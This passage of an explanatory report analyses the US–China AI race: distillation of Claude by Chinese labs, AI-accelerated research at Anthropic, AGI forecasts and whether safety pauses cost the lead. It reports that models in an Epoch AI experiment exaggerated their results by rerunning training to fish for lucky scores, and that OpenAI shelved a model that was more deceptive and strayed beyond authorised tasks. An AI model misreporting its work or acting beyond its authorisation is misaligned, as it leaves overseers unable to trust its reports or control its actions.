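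The Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed all the details, Qi writes, so nobody can say how much distillation contributed to each model. But Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as the "back door" Chinese laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves them from building their own supply of data. Chan wants to prevent distillation campaigns but doesn't think they fully explain China's progress, since American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese companies' papers.

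American companies have responded by sharing information about suspicious accounts and making it harder to collect Claude's reasoning in bulk. The White House issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Such a law would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, but it could deter resellers and cloud providers from helping one.

It isn't clear how well any of this has worked. The first measures didn't prevent Kimi K3, which came out five months after the February accusation and brought China unusually close to the frontier. The gap did widen between late October and December, after Anthropic's new restrictions, and Ahmed attributes this to both the crackdown and the export controls. But American companies released several strong models in those weeks, which would have widened the gap anyway. The rule on rented chips can't have had much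 effect yet, because existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence.

### Whether distillation can carry a follower past the leader

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. Even a perfect copy only matches the original, and by then the leader has usually built a better model. The follower can't start collecting answers until the leader releases a model, and then needs time to train its own. Distillation alone therefore leaves the follower at least a few months behind, and further behind if the leader uses its best models internally before selling access to them.

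A model trained on the outputs of another model, its "teacher", can outperform that teacher on tasks where answers are easy to check. If the teacher solves a type of mathematics problem 30 per cent of the time, it has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one correct solution in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7^10). A lab that trains its own model only on the correct solutions may get one that succeeds on the first attempt much more than 30 per cent of the time. The lab can also combine the strengths of several teachers, then add its own reinforcement learning.

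Leading labs can use all of these tricks too. Anthropic can filter Claude's answers in the same way, with more compute and with unreleased models. Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that improving on someone else's model gets harder as models get larger, and large models are the ones a follower would most need to improve on.

A Chinese company could overtake the leader only if it found a better method of its own or the leader slowed down. Distillation makes finding a better method somewhat more likely, because a company that can copy most of what it needs can use its scarce chips for the few ideas nobody else has tried.

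## Whether faster progress would widen the lead

Automated AI research could let the country with the best systems improve them faster than its rivals can. Its lead might then keep growing without any new advantage in chips or people. One American company, Anthropic, has probably been improving its models about twice as fast over the past year as before, and AI seems to be part of the reason. But Chinese companies use AI in their research too, and in late 2026 they were still about as far behind as they had been on average since 2023.

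### How a six-month lag could come to matter more

The best American score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a follower that is six months behind trails by about 7 points. If the leader improves five times as fast and the follower is still six months behind, the gap grows to about 35 points, which is as much as the leader gained in two and a half years at the earlier rate.

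A follower can stay six months behind only if it eventually speeds up as much as the leader. If it doesn't speed up at all, the gap grows much faster. The table starts with the two countries 7 points apart.

| Leader's speed | Gap if the follower stays six months behind | Gap after a year if the follower doesn't speed up | Time the follower would then need to gain that many points |
|---|---|---|---|
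| Unchanged | 7 points | 7 points | 6 months |
| 1.9 times | 13 points | 20 points | 17 months |
| 5 times | 35 points | 63 points | 4.5 years |

Automated research could produce this kind of acceleration because AI researchers are software. Suppose a company takes six months to discover methods that halve the compute each AI researcher needs. The same chips can then run twice as many of them to look for the next halving. If each halving takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, because the easy ideas are gone, it takes three-quarters as long, so the next two take 4.5 and 3.4 months. But if each halving takes three times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows down.

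Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With this formula, doubling the number of AI researchers without giving them more compute makes progress only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If each halving takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, that is just too little to produce an acceleration, and the halvings take 6, 6.1 and 6.3 months. (This assumes that the new methods don't make experiments cheaper, which some of them would.)

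Whether research accelerates or slows down therefore depends on small changes in these numbers, and nobody knows the numbers well. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

Theft could keep the gap small even if research takes off. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A stolen model would close the gap, but only briefly. A Chinese project that ran the model on half as much compute as the leading American project would have half as many AI researchers and half as much compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, it would progress half as fast, so it would have to keep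 stealing to keep up.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

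METR based the public part of this estimate on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. It compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with their rate of increase from March 2024 until then. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

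Part of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The American lead could therefore grow for some time before public rankings showed it.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. If AI causes 80 per cent of the increase in speed from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

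Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute then causes some of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that AI's own share is less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain (measured in logarithms), so AI's share would be roughly 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent, or 44 per cent. If Tadepalli is right, a company needs many more chips to get the full benefit of AI researchers, which would help the United States because China is short of chips.

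Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this in three steps. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the team that assessed Anthropic.

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute as well as on methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
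2. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must increase four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That raises the necessary increase to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but the agreement is limited evidence because people often misjudge their own productivity and Cotra says the right figure could be much higher or lower.

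Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR took no payment for the work, but one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks after METR published its estimate, and investors may well have liked the idea of research that speeds itself up.

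Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a reason for concern. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July.

### Whether AI can invent new methods

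AI models looked much less impressive as researchers in an experiment by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique that would improve on a strong existing one. It judged them against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of processing time on AI chips, equivalent to running one chip for about four months.

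On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. But its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for the extra time reduces the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such a model would need people to check everything it reported, and the checking would take up some of the time the model saved.

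The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later. The models still couldn't match the paper's results, so they had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as finding one. But the test covered only one method, with a small budget, and the models may do better with other methods.

Kirgis and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI's research ability use narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

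These failures are compatible with METR's estimate because METR measured a company in which people still choose the ideas. AI can save them a lot of time by writing code, running experiments and finding errors, even if it rarely produces a good idea. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

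Chinese companies can get some of the same help from their own models. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI's help made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. Chinese companies are about six months behind, so they might now get that much help while American companies get 1.7 times. If both would gain 14 points a year without that help, American models would gain 24 points and Chinese models 17, so a 7-point gap would double in a year. The real gap could grow faster, because China has fewer chips to run AI researchers on, or more slowly, because the other American companies may not have sped up as much as Anthropic.

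The first months of Anthropic's acceleration don't seem to have widened the national lead. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the best American score on Epoch AI's index rose by 12 points and the best Chinese score by 11. However, the gap on Artificial Analysis's index has grown since late October. In 钛媒体, Qi Ruifeng suggests that self-improving research may be one reason, since the strongest American models are now used to build their successors as well as being sold as products. That could be right, but new restrictions on copying and a burst of American releases could equally explain why the gap grew over six weeks.

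### When AGI might arrive

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Others give similar dates for somewhat different milestones. Shane Legg gives a 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis, who uses a more demanding definition, said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

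A much larger group of experts expected a longer wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts together gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But they answered before the first reasoning models existed, and forecast timelines have become much shorter since then.

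Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI could replace the best researchers:

- Extrapolating AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gave late 2027.
- Extrapolating staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when they also assumed the slower speed for May.

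These dates agree partly because the forecasters relied on much of the same evidence. The METR report influenced them more than anything else, so an error in it would affect most of their results.

Their record is also mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November.

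A result that surprising is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. If progress has really sped up 1.4 times, which is METR's figure for all developers, and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, then AI makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. AGI in 2027 or 2028 is a serious possibility, but a country would be unwise to plan only for that.

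If AGI arrives in those years, automated research will probably widen the American lead. The United States would start with about seven times China's compute, and China could not yet make enough advanced chips. Faster progress would also turn a lag of six to eight months into a larger gap in capability. The main danger to the lead would be theft, followed by a Chinese decision to pool chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate.

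Automated research might instead help China in the mid-2030s. Automated researchers benefit whichever country can run the most of them and give them the most compute for experiments. If China had overtaken the United States in compute by then, faster research would widen a Chinese lead. A small advantage in today's models would matter little after eight or ten years of further progress.

### Whether slowing down would forfeit the lead

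In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

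The decision did very little to reduce the United States' lead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a few weeks after the planned release date of its predecessor, and it immediately ranked above every Chinese model. In the meantime, Anthropic's models were ahead of China's. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But as long as several American companies are ahead of China, one of them can be careful without giving up the national lead.

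A limit on all the leading companies could reduce the US lead more. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limit over time, but each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

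OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It equals *e* raised to the model's average logarithmic prediction error, which developers reduce in training. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Under an agreed limit, no company could go below a set perplexity without showing that it had adequate safeguards.

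Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. Using perplexity as the measure would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

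Such a limit would protect the American lead only if Chinese companies accepted it too. One advantage of perplexity is that outsiders can measure it on any open-weight model. So they could check most of the best Chinese models more easily than the closed American ones, but they couldn't check a model that a Chinese company kept secret.

Ordinary safety rules cost far less than a limit on models' abilities. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers laws that require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that the tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 per cent, and stricter rules might add another 1 per cent.

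If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, these rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander counts a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by only three to six days. Even if they cost five times as much, the United States would lose two to four weeks.

Some rules could also make the lead more secure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. If this prevented one theft of a frontier model, the United States would keep far more of its lead than it would lose by following the rules. Alexander also argues that decisions about selling chips to China matter much more than any safety rule under discussion.

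The opposing view is that any delay is too risky for the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Faster progress strengthens this argument. A month's delay means losing about one point of progress on Epoch AI's index at the usual rate, but nearly six points if research is moving five times as fast. A country that paused just before research sped up could give up the most valuable months of its lead.

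Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is dangerous even for the country that is ahead, because it might still lose. Fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could also make governments quicker to attack in a crisis. And a country might build an AI that nobody can control, in which case being first wouldn't protect it. They add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American race could provoke China into joining.

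Even so, if only American companies paused, their lead would shrink, because Chinese companies will keep improving their models whether or not Beijing is racing. Chinese companies could catch up in about six to eight months, or sooner if they copied more. Their progress would probably slow after that, because they would have nobody ahead of them to copy. A pause of a month or two would use up part of the lead, while a pause of a year would probably end it.

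A pause that both countries observed would preserve the gap between their models. A few weeks of testing would not give China enough time to catch up in chips, but a long pause would, which is the drawback of delaying superintelligence until 2040.
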